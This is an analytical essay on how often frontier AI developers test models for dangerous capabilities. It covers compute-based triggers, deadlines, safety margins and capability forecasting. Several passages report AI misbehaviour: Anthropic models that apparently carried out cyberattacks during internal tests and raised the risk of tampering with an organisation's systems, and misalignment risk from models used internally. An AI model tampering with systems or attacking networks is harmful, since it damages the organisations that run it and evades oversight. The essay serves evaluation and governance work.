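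A model tested partway through training may look weaker than the same training would make it look later. Anthropic warned that such a model has not yet gone through all its fine-tuning, and that performance may not rise in step with compute in the middle of a run. It promised to fine-tune models for these tests, and suggested that it might also compensate by making the tasks easier.

A rule of this kind also catches gradual change, as long as the developer compares each model with the last one it fully tested. Three releases that each improve on the one before by a factor of 1.6 together produce a fourfold increase, though each step is small. Anthropic's 2025 rule used the last fully tested model as its baseline. If the company had compared each release only with the previous one, it could have released a long series of small improvements without ever running a full test.

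### Gains that effective compute misses

Anthropic's 2025 definition covered only what a model learns in pretraining, but developers now get much of their progress from other sources. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Suppose a developer has two copies of a pretrained model and trains one of them for weeks on exploiting software flaws. The two copies share the same pretraining, so they have equal effective compute by this definition, even though only one may be able to break into the defended network.

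Even a small amount of extra training may matter. The 2023 policy counted a model as dangerous if it could reach the danger threshold with further work costing less than 1% as much as its training. An increase that small barely changes the compute total and would not trigger a test under a fourfold rule.

Other gains require no training. A model with a 5% chance of breaking into a network on each attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, if the attempts are independent. The extra attempts require only more computation at run time. Connecting the model to better hacking tools could also raise its chance of success on each attempt without changing its effective compute.

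Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, causes a different problem. The small model picks up many of the larger one's skills with much less compute, so a developer that counts only the compute it used to train the small model would place that model far down the scale. Measuring performance helps, but only if the tests cover the skills the small model picked up. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers this case separately. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which collects companies' testing rules, OpenAI applies its framework to distilled models and small updates if their capabilities have increased by an unexpectedly large amount.

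Developers have known about most of these gaps from the start. OpenAI's 2023 rule listed algorithmic breakthroughs as a separate reason to test, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and NAVER each added a three-month deadline. By 2025, Anthropic allowed up to six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements between full tests. It said it used calendar time because it had no metric to estimate the effect of these improvements more precisely.

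The hardest gap to close is that some skills improve faster than the average. Suppose a developer gives equal weight to coding and science, and its new model has gained eightfold on coding and nothing on science. The average gain is 1.5 doublings, or 2.8-fold, so the fourfold rule does not require a test. Yet an eightfold gain in a coding-related danger would exceed a sixfold buffer.

OpenAI's models may have shown something like this in 2025, when their capture-the-flag scores nearly tripled in three months. At ninefold yearly growth, effective compute would rise by a factor of only 1.7 in that time, too little to trigger a test even under a twofold rule. OpenAI has not published the effective compute of the two models, so the real factor may have been larger. The higher-scoring model was also a specialised coding model, the kind that an average across subjects would underrate.

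A developer can reduce this problem by measuring each area separately and testing as soon as one of them crosses the threshold. OpenAI's 2023 safeguards similarly applied when any one risk category became more severe, because capabilities in different areas do not necessarily improve at the same rate. Using this approach for test intervals would mean testing more often, and the developer would need a reliable curve for every area. The developer would still miss a skill that none of its datasets covered.

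### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, with a measure called perplexity as a shared metric (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). The limits would rest only partly on perplexity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. Under their plan, companies would need to have safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

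Perplexity is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the cross-entropy loss. It is the number of equally likely options a model is in effect choosing between when it predicts the next piece of text. In the earlier example, the baseline model's loss of 2.0 corresponds to a perplexity of 7.4, and the new model's loss of 1.905 corresponds to 6.7. A limit on perplexity would therefore be close to a limit on effective compute, measured the way Anthropic first proposed in 2023.

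Such a measure would be useful because it is cheap to run, gives a result for any model that predicts text, and changes smoothly as pretraining improves, so companies could see a limit approaching. They could use it without agreeing on which dangerous tasks to test or publishing tasks that might themselves be hazardous. They would still need to agree on a test text that none of their models had trained on, and on a common unit, such as perplexity per character, because different models divide text into different pieces. The agreement would have to be precise, since in the example a fourfold increase in effective compute lowers perplexity by only 9%.

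However, perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable. A limit on it would restrict how well a model predicts text, but not how well it hacks, plans or does research. A company that reached the limit could keep improving those skills through reinforcement learning, run-time computation and better tools. It would also have a reason to make its models look worse at prediction than they are, for instance by reporting the perplexity of a version that fine-tuning had made worse at predicting text. If companies did this, perplexity would become a poorer guide to capability once the limit took effect.

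This is a strong case against using perplexity alone as a limit, which Pachocki did not propose, but a weaker one against using it to help schedule tests. A developer can test a model whenever perplexity falls a lot without skipping tests when it falls only a little. The developer also has less to gain from manipulating the figure, because crossing the threshold would require a round of tests but would not stop training. It would need other triggers for the gains that perplexity misses, like those that companies with compute rules have always used.

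### Which rules still apply

Most companies no longer schedule tests by a fixed multiple of compute. Among the testing rules that METR collected in December 2025, only those of Anthropic and NAVER still used one. OpenAI's rule at that time covered every frontier model it planned to release. It also covered AI agents that substantially advanced the frontier, even if OpenAI used them only internally. Google DeepMind assessed the first release of each new frontier model, and later versions if they had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Neither company said how large an improvement had to be to require testing.

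Anthropic replaced the policy containing its fourfold rule in February 2026. The new version centres on published risk reports and has its own timing rules. Anthropic wrote that it could not specify in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, because AI was developing too fast. It now recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety in each case, and acknowledges that people may disagree about what counts as a good one.

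NAVER dropped its sixfold rule in July 2026. Its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) contains neither the multiple nor the accompanying quarterly schedule. Lee (2026) reported for the Korean news outlet Edaily that the company has shifted its focus from the performance of individual models to the services people use. NAVER's services now combine several models, some from other companies, and the same model can carry different risks in different services. One could learn little about such a system from the effective compute of any one model.

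METR's example policy for an imaginary developer still uses compute multiples, with light tests at every doubling. The EU's Code of Practice also allows them. It requires companies that sign it to run light tests at suitable trigger points throughout a model's life, and METR quotes the passage that lists training compute as one possible trigger, alongside time, stages of development and computation at run time. Each company chooses its own triggers, so it could test at every twofold increase in compute, at every sixfold increase, or without any compute rule.

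## Spacing tests by calendar, release or event

Fine-tuning, better tools and other work after pretraining can make a model more dangerous without triggering a compute rule, so companies with such rules also set testing deadlines. Anthropic had no metric for these gains, but a footnote in its October 2024 policy, which Zach Stein-Perlman quotes in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), gave an "informal estimate" of threefold a year. Stein-Perlman, who compares AI companies' safety policies, thought the figure might be too high. At that rate, six months of work after pretraining would be worth a 1.7-fold increase in effective compute.

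### From three months to six

Anthropic's first deadline was three months, and in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days late. It disclosed this that October and said its teams had used the extra days to improve their elicitation, which made the tests better. It extended the deadline to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". Anthropic wrote in the policy's changelog that the three-month rule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough tests and better methods.

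Other gaps the company disclosed at the same time suggest that its testing did need work. Some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. These take little work to add, so the teams may have been short of time, although Anthropic did not give that as the reason. It considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. A member of its stress-testing team was more precise in the discussion of Stein-Perlman's post, saying that the tests had significantly under-elicited the models, but that the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to push them over.

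In the earlier worked example, halving the elicitation gap helped slightly more than halving the test interval when yearly growth was ninefold, but less when it was 81-fold. Testing less often but with better elicitation is therefore reasonable when progress is slow, but harder to defend as progress speeds up. Anthropic gave no figure for how much its elicitation improved.

The same revision dropped the sixfold safety buffer. Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It replaced the number with informal estimates of how further training and research would change a model's results.

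In the 2024 footnote, the company estimated total growth of about 35-fold a year by multiplying the threefold gain from work after pretraining by yearly growth of 4.2-fold in training compute and 2.8-fold in algorithmic efficiency. At that pace, a model gains 2.4-fold in three months and 5.9-fold in six. A sixfold buffer would have left a factor of 2.5 for errors under the old three-month deadline and almost nothing under the new six-month one. The fourfold rule would not have helped much, because compute and algorithms alone would have taken nearly seven months to produce a fourfold increase. The 35-fold figure is a rough average for leading models from 2018 to 2024, and one company's models could have improved faster or slower.

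### Shorter intervals close to the danger threshold

Stein-Perlman thought testing every six months was fine in 2024, but not for models closer to being dangerous or when AI progress is faster. With a six-month interval, a company could release a model because an earlier one had been outside the safety buffer at some point in the past six months. Stein-Perlman would rather the company tested the final model before release, but conceded that this is costly, delays the release and gives companies a reason to rush their tests. Tying tests to a release date can therefore cause the same problem Anthropic had with its three-month deadline.

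The replies mostly discussed a different complaint, about the policy's wording. The 2024 policy said that Anthropic would "routinely" check whether six months had passed since the last full assessment and, if so, carry out another. An Anthropic employee read this as a commitment to a full assessment at least every six months. Stein-Perlman disagreed, pointing out that if "routinely" means every two months, one check might come five and a half months after the last assessment, when no new one is due, and the next only after seven and a half.

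Another commenter defended the policy for specifying when a round must start instead of when it must end. A developer can't know in advance how long a full round will take, and the commenter presumed this had caused the three-day breach. But the commenter agreed that Anthropic could not quite promise a full assessment every six months on these terms. Stein-Perlman worried less about Anthropic testing too rarely than about loose wording making it hard for outsiders to say what the company had committed to. The breach shows why precise wording is useful, since Anthropic could discover and report that it was three days late only because its rule gave a number.

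None of these replies answered the objection about models close to danger, which the margin formula supports. Rearranged, it gives the longest safe interval for a model at a known distance from the danger threshold:

test interval = (distance − elicitation gap − z × combined random error) ÷ growth rate − response time

With the figures from the earlier worked example and ninefold yearly growth, the next test of a model that seems to be six doublings below the danger threshold can be almost eight months away. At four and a half doublings the interval is two months, and at four it is about a week. A fixed six-month deadline is too strict for the first model and far too loose for the other two.

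Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both raised the idea of testing more often as models get closer to being dangerous, but neither has specified how much closer a model must get before it should be tested more often.

### What six months can hide

A calendar rule also gets weaker as progress speeds up, even if nobody changes it. In November 2026 METR estimated that the time horizons of AI models, mostly on software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months. Its estimate in early 2025 was about seven months. The growth between two tests is:

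growth = 2^(test interval ÷ doubling time)

Time horizons grow 1.8-fold in six months if they double every seven months, and 3.2-fold if they double every 3.6 months. A model that could complete ten-hour tasks in January would have a successor in July that could complete 18-hour tasks at the slower rate and 32-hour tasks at the faster rate.

Suppose a developer believes that models become dangerous at a time horizon of 100 hours and sets its warning line at 40 hours, which leaves a safety margin of a factor of 2.5. At the slower rate, the successor to a model just under the warning line would reach 72 hours after six months, so the next round of tests would give the developer a warning in time. At the faster rate, the successor would reach 127 hours, so the developer's first warning would come from a model that was already dangerous. To limit growth between rounds to 1.8-fold at the faster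 rate, the developer would have to test every 3.1 months, which is close to the interval that Anthropic gave up in 2024.

Loose wording widens the gap. In Stein-Perlman's example, the full assessment starts seven and a half months after the previous one. If it takes a month, the developer gets the results after eight and a half months, when time horizons would have grown 5.1-fold at the faster rate.

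These factors describe a trend across the best models of several companies. A single company's models improve in steps, so a particular six months might bring no new model or two large jumps. Time horizons on software tasks are also a poor guide to some dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

### Releases, changes and deadlines

Most developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, now tie their tests to events. Microsoft's rules were an exception among those METR collected in December 2025, allowing at most six months between assessments.

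Testing before release has a big advantage over testing by calendar, because the developer can examine the model that people will use, with its final fine-tuning and tools. Google DeepMind's trigger for later versions, a meaningful gain in capability, is less reliable, because the developer has to measure a new version before it knows whether the trigger applies, and someone has to decide what counts as meaningful. An outsider could check whether a company had missed a six-month deadline, but would struggle to prove that it had overlooked a meaningful change.

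In the EU's Code of Practice, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a company to carry out a full risk assessment before it places a model on the market, and again if it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The reasons listed include further training, new tools, more computation at run time, new uses, serious incidents, and better testing methods that could reveal something the original assessment missed. If the company deliberately changes a released model, it must finish the new assessment before it offers the changed version.

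The Code also requires a company to update its reports to the AI Office at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. A model is exempt if it has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it in less than a month, or if it is about as safe as a model the company has already assessed. Each update must draw on a full assessment, but the company can reuse parts that are still appropriate.

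Anthropic's current policy sets deadlines for reports but not for tests. Version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used only internally, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) or from automated research.

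California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Summaries are due every three months by default, but a company can propose another reasonable schedule.

| Rule | Events that trigger it | Calendar limit | What is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (December 2025) | Release of a frontier model; internal agent that substantially advances the frontier | None | Tests |
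| Google DeepMind (December 2025) | First release of a frontier model; meaningfully more capable version | No fixed limit | Tests |
| Microsoft | Time since the last assessment | 6 months | Tests |
| EU Code of Practice | Placing a model on the market; loss of confidence in the safety case | 6 months, with exceptions | Full assessment and updated report |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Release of a significantly more capable model; finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | 3 to 6 months | Published report or analysis |
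| California SB 53 | Time since the last summary | 3 months, or another reasonable schedule | Summary of assessments of internal use |

A company can meet a reporting deadline with old test results. SB 53 requires a summary of assessments every three months, but that doesn't determine how often the company has to carry them out. Anthropic must include test results for each model that a risk report covers, but it doesn't have to produce those results by any particular date.

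Reports also go out of date. Anthropic may describe its models as they were up to 30 days before publication. It introduced this lag in July 2026 so that it could write more thorough reports without adding recent changes at short notice, and it gave much the same reason for moving to six-month tests in 2024. If the next report comes six months later, the public may be relying on a description that is seven months old. In that period, time horizons could have grown 3.9-fold at the faster rate. The separate analyses reduce this problem when the company notices a significant change. The three-to-six-month range also lets Anthropic report more often when progress speeds up, but doesn't require it to.

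### Models that nobody outside has seen

Testing before release makes the most sense for dangers that start at release, such as strangers using a model to plan an attack. Theft of the weights, misuse by employees and harm caused by the model itself can all happen before release.

By August 2026, Anthropic had developed two successors to its Claude Mythos 5 model. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the stronger one, Model 2, was a "noticeable improvement", and staff were already using it heavily to write software and automate engineering work. A developer that tested only before release could use such a model internally for months without a full round of tests. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they would grow 1.8-fold during three months of internal use before release.

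Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covered Model 2, described a review that the company carries out before it deploys a model internally, without waiting for a release. The report also listed as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, which would undermine any schedule that assumes gradual growth.

In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating for one group of risks from "very low" to "low". These risks, such as a model tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions, are smaller than that of a biological attack. SC Media reports that the company cited recent security incidents, including cyberattacks that three of its models had carried out during internal tests. The harm did not depend on the models being released, and a test before internal use would not necessarily have prevented it, because it happened during testing. A developer therefore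 needs some evidence about a model before running the most realistic tests, and can get that evidence from easier tests in a more isolated setting.

The 30-day rule for internal models covers part of this period. The 30 days start when Anthropic decides that a model could pose significantly greater risks, not when staff start using it, and the policy sets no deadline for that decision. If the decision took a month, the public analysis could appear two months after the model went into use. The earlier internal review should help the company act sooner, but outsiders would still have to wait for the public analysis.

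A model can also become dangerous during training, which is a reason to run some of the Code's light tests at that stage. A company that tests only the finished model may already have stored dangerous weights for weeks under security meant for a weaker model.

### Frequent light tests and occasional full ones

A full round takes too long to repeat every week. The Code requires companies to give their testers enough time to design, debug and run tests and analyse the results, and suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. That is four weeks, close to the month that Anthropic aimed for in 2025. A developer that ran a full round every three months would spend about a third of its time testing, even if its teams covered all the dangers in parallel.

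Many rules therefore use two stages. The developer runs light automated tests often and starts a full round if the results have changed enough. In Anthropic's 2024 policy, a preliminary assessment decided whether a comprehensive one was due. Under the Code, light tests, monitoring of released models and reports of serious incidents can lead to a deeper or full assessment.

The main gain is speed. Suppose a developer runs an automatic test every week, and a model's capabilities make a large jump the day after one of them. The next test detects the jump within a week, and the full results arrive four weeks later. If the developer instead ran only the full four-week round every six months, it might wait almost seven months for those results. At the faster growth rate, time horizons would grow 1.2-fold in five weeks and 3.9-fold in seven months.

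Using light tests to decide when to run full ones works only if the light tests respond to the same changes. A set of programming puzzles might detect progress towards breaking into a defended network, but would give little evidence of whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. As with the repeated tests in Bova and colleagues' model, running a light test more often doesn't help if it misses the skill every time. A developer with two stages therefore still needs a deadline for a full round, even if the light test results haven't changed.

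Using light tests to justify skipping a full round of testing is riskier than using them to decide when to start one. The Code allows companies to skip on this basis in some cases. A company can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed if, among other conditions, the new model scores no higher on light benchmarks of general ability and of the danger in question. The company may ignore small increases that don't materially raise the risk. The Code also requires a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement errors in this comparison, but again gives no number. If an old benchmark is so easy that both models get nearly everything right, their scores will match even if their abilities differ widely.

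### A waiting period after training

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would require a wait before a new model is used to build the next one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five principles, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted one of 14 days.

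Once Anthropic has trained a model that pushes the frontier forward, it will wait two weeks before putting that model to work on developing better ones, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it might get longer. Weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

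A fourteen-day wait contains ten business days, half the number the Code suggests for a competent evaluation. A wait of sixty to ninety days contains about 43 to 64, enough for a full round of tests and at least a month to act on the results. In fourteen days, a developer could run automatic tests and take a first look at the model, but it would have to start the longer tests before training ended or let the model begin research work before those tests were finished.

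A waiting period can also slow growth. If each new model let a developer build a successor with four times the effective compute in four months, and all work on the successor had to wait for the new model, effective compute would grow 64-fold a year without a waiting period. A 14-day wait would reduce this to 42-fold, a 60-day wait to 16-fold and a 90-day wait to 11-fold. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models would continue the research during the wait. A wait slows progress more when the new model contributes more to research, which is also when a fixed test interval is least adequate.

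The two periods differ partly because of competition. Amodei described even a six-week delay as "very substantial", since leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waited 90 days alone could lose most of its lead, whereas a law would impose the same delay on its American rivals. Another proposed principle, as Constantin explains, would require companies to assess risks earlier, each time they started training a new frontier model or deploying one internally. At the start of training there is no new model to test, so that assessment has to combine the previous model's results with a forecast of how much better the next one will be.

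Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. Neither news account mentions such a condition for the 14-day wait. If a test needs 20 business days, the model could start work on its successor before the testers know whether that is safe.

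## How far ahead capabilities can be predicted

A developer that assesses a model before training it has to predict what the finished model will be able to do. Developers can forecast training loss well and averages over many tests fairly well. Scores on a single test often differ from the forecast, and it is hardest to predict when a model will first do a task that no earlier model could. Safety margins depend mostly on this hardest kind of prediction, because the dangerous tasks are usually ones that current models fail.

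### Training loss, averages and single tests

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes training loss as highly predictable from compute, but describes what a model with a given loss can do as much harder to predict.

Loss closely tracks ability only among models trained on the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes research in which such models had similar abilities at the same loss, even when they differed in size, architecture or how they split text into tokens. But developers often change the data between generations. Snell and colleagues compared two series of open models, OpenLLaMA V1 and V2, that differ only in their training data. The V2 models began to do better than chance on exam questions at a higher loss than the V1 models did, so a developer that had fitted its curve to V1 would have expected the skill to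 appear in V2 later than it did.

Averages over many tests are easier to predict than single scores because some of the errors cancel. If forecasts for 25 tests are each typically off by 10 points, and the errors are independent, the forecast for the average will typically be off by only 2 points. The errors don't cancel if a new training method raises all the scores at once.

AI capabilities may have jumped ahead of their earlier trend in autumn 2026. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, higher than the trend before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. Astra held the previous record, at 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain from a single release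 equalled about four months of growth.

OpenAI had not yet released Astra in August, so on the old trend the record would have risen by up to four points anyway by the time Fable 5.2 beat it. That gain exceeded the trend by only about a point, which suggests that averages remain fairly predictable over a few months.

Forecasts for single tests are much less reliable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data on how test scores change with loss and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could alter the trend completely. Another curve might fit some of the other 61% of cases, but a developer would have to know which curve to use before seeing the results.

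On some tasks, scores fall as models improve, or fall at first and rise later. A developer that tested only while scores were falling would conclude that its models were becoming less dangerous. *Small-Scale Experiments* adds that careful scoring removes only some of this irregularity.

### Predicting a skill that no model has yet

Forecasting a score is much easier once models have begun to succeed, because there is no trend to extrapolate when every existing model scores no better than chance. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI predicted how well GPT-4 would do on a task using models with about a thousandth of its compute, a gap of ten doublings. Those smaller models could already do some of the task.

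Snell and colleagues found a partial way to predict when models will become able to do a task. Fine-tuning on examples of the task lets weaker models succeed at it, and more examples let even weaker models succeed. By fine-tuning weak models on different numbers of examples, the researchers could work out when a stronger model would succeed with only a few examples in its prompt.

They described a model's score with a line that is flat at first and then rises:

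score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

B is the score from guessing, and A is how steeply the score rises once the skill appears. E is the loss at which the skill appears, and it depends on the number of examples, D:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

The values of k, α and C were estimated from the fine-tuned models. Setting D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt then gives the loss at which a model should manage the task without fine-tuning.

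They tested the method on OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They fitted the curve only to versions of the smallest model saved at different points in its training, and used the two larger models to see when the skill actually appeared. On all four tests, the prediction was well within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the most capable of the saved versions to see how early they could have made a successful prediction.

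| Test | Furthest successful prediction, in compute | Months of warning at 9-fold yearly growth | Months of warning at 81-fold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3-fold | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9-fold | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3-fold | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9-fold | 3.5 | 1.8 |

The warning times in months are based on the growth rates in the earlier worked example and on the assumption that all the growth comes from training compute. If safeguards take three months to build, a 1.9-fold warning leaves about two weeks to spare at the slower growth rate, but at the faster rate the safeguards would be more than a month late.

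These distances are the best cases. On GSM8K, one prediction failed between two that succeeded, probably because of noise. The tolerance was also fairly wide, as another experiment by Snell and colleagues suggests. They applied the method to LLaMA 2, a family of models from Meta, and APPS, a hard programming test. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems. Snell and colleagues predicted that the skill would appear at a loss about 0.15 lower, or about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check this on.

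On that curve, lowering the loss by 0.15 takes a 4.6-fold increase in model size, so an error of 0.1 in loss would equal a nearly threefold difference in size. A prediction could count as successful in the main experiment and still be off by more than a factor of two in size. Most errors were smaller than the limit for success, but a developer should include them in its safety margin.

The method would be harder to use on a dangerous skill. To predict when its models could break into a defended company network, a developer would need to collect many worked examples of break-ins and train a model on them. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may help less with tasks that combine many skills, as a long cyberattack does, and that the method may not work for models trained in other ways, such as by distillation. Their 2024 result suggests that developers can get some warning before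 any model succeeds, but perhaps only one or two doublings of training compute ahead.

### How much of a jump comes from the scoring

Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many abilities seem to appear suddenly only because of how researchers score them. As Snell and colleagues describe the argument, jumps mostly appear on all-or-nothing measures, such as whether an answer exactly matches the correct one. Measures that give partial credit, such as the probability the model assigns to the right answer, should rise smoothly.

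Suppose a cyberattack has ten equally hard steps, and a model must complete each one before it can attempt the next. If the model succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it completes the whole attack about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If its success rate on each step rises to 95%, that figure rises to about 60%. The developer could therefore see a jump in how often the model completes the attack, even though its success rate on each step improved steadily.

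| Success on each step | Average steps completed, out of ten | Success on the whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.6% |
| 80% | 3.6 | 11% |
| 90% | 5.9 | 35% |
| 95% | 7.6 | 60% |

If the failure rate on each step halves every six months, the rows of the table are six months apart. If the first row is January and a developer considers a model dangerous once it completes half of its attacks, the developer's models will reach that threshold about 15 months later, in April of the following year. A developer that records how many steps each model completes can see the trend from the start. One that runs the whole attack ten times and counts only complete successes will almost certainly record zero in January. It has about a one in three chance of recording zero again in July. If it does, its first sign of trouble may come the next January, three months before its models reach the threshold.

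The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and was the first model to finish, in 3 runs out of 10. On an all-or-nothing score, the best result would have risen from zero to 30%, while the average number of steps completed rose by about a third.

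Assuming equal difficulty for every step overestimates how often these models finished. If all 32 steps were equally hard and each run ended at the first failure, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish about 22% of its runs, and one that averaged 22 would finish about 46%. Both models finished less often than that. Each had only ten runs, but the most likely reason is that a few steps were much harder than the rest. A developer that extrapolates from the average number of steps completed may therefore expect success too early, and then be surprised by how quickly it comes once a model gets past the hardest step.

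Snell and colleagues had two replies to Schaeffer's argument. First, smooth scoring doesn't always remove the jump. When they scored MMLU and CommonsenseQA by the probability of the right answer, the abilities still appeared suddenly. Second, what matters in practice may be all or nothing. An attacker who completes nine of ten steps but fails the last steals nothing, so the harm can appear suddenly even if the underlying skills grew gradually.

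That reply is right about harm, but it doesn't make graded scores less useful for warning. The developer still has to work out how high the graded score can go before the whole attack becomes likely, and the results from The Last Ones suggest that simple arithmetic isn't enough to work that out.

### Forecasts of time horizons against the outcome

For multi-step tasks, the best-known trend is in METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly by paying people to attempt it. They then run the model on the same tasks, fit a curve to how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and find the length at which that chance is 50%.

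In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. METR's researchers calculated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every four months since 2024. A forecaster had to choose between the longer record and the more recent one, which was based on fewer models. Over the next 20 months, doubling every seven months would have raised the longest time horizon to about 7 hours, and doubling every four months would have raised it to about 32 hours.

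In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. The slower trend was too low by 1.9 doublings, and the faster one was too high by 0.2.

The comparison is rough because METR measured the 27 hours on new, harder tasks, since results on its older tasks were unreliable above 16 hours. On the older tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours in November 2025. Growth from five hours to 27 in a year is a doubling about every five months, slower than METR's current estimate of 3.6 months. The new tasks may well give the same model a shorter time horizon than the old ones did, in which case the slower trend was even further off.

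In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* looked back at arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. METR measured the time horizon of GPT-5, released that month, at 2 hours 17 minutes. Progress had been faster than the historical rate, but with no very large jumps.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a more precise forecast on 14 January 2026. Cotra's median for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Weeks later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra called this much too conservative and guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon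 at about 14.5 hours in February. It lowered the estimate to about 12 hours in March after correcting a bug, with a plausible range of 5 to 66.

| Forecast | Predicted time horizon | Error against 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months from March 2025 | 7 hours | 1.9 doublings too low |
| Doubling every four months from March 2025 | 32 hours | 0.2 doublings too high |
| Cotra's median, January 2026 | 24 hours | 0.2 doublings too low |
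| Cotra's revised guess, early 2026 | Over 100 hours | At least 1.9 doublings too high |

Cotra's forecasts were for the end of December, and another six weeks of growth at the current pace would raise 27 hours to about 35, which is still inside the January range and far below the revised guess. Because the tasks changed, nobody can score these forecasts exactly, but the January forecast has held up better than the revised one. Cotra seems to have revised the estimate too far in response to a single surprising result, from a test that had become almost too easy for the model.

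The choice of past period affected the forecast more than anything else. Cotra calculated what the trend from each period would have implied for the end of 2026, starting from five hours. The trend since 2019 gave about 16 hours, the trend since 2024 gave 43, and the trend from 2025 alone gave 54. The highest figure is more than three times the lowest, although all three came from the same set of measurements. Cotra concluded that relying on the last year would have been better than relying on the last seven.

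That rule would have worked well in March 2025, but it isn't safe in general, because a recent trend can also end. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, found that time horizons were growing tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same as METR's estimate in November 2026, so the figures did not yet show a slowdown.

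### How solid the trend is

Changing the tasks can change the measured trend as well as the latest score. When METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the models were the same (METR, 2026). Over a year, that is the difference between 4.6-fold and 6.9-fold growth.

Uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks matters less for the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for error in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons were less certain, and a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, or 1.2 doublings. Such an error is tolerable if a developer sets its warning line and its danger threshold on the same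 tasks, because both shift together, but not if it takes the threshold from elsewhere, for example by deciding that any model able to do a month's work is dangerous.

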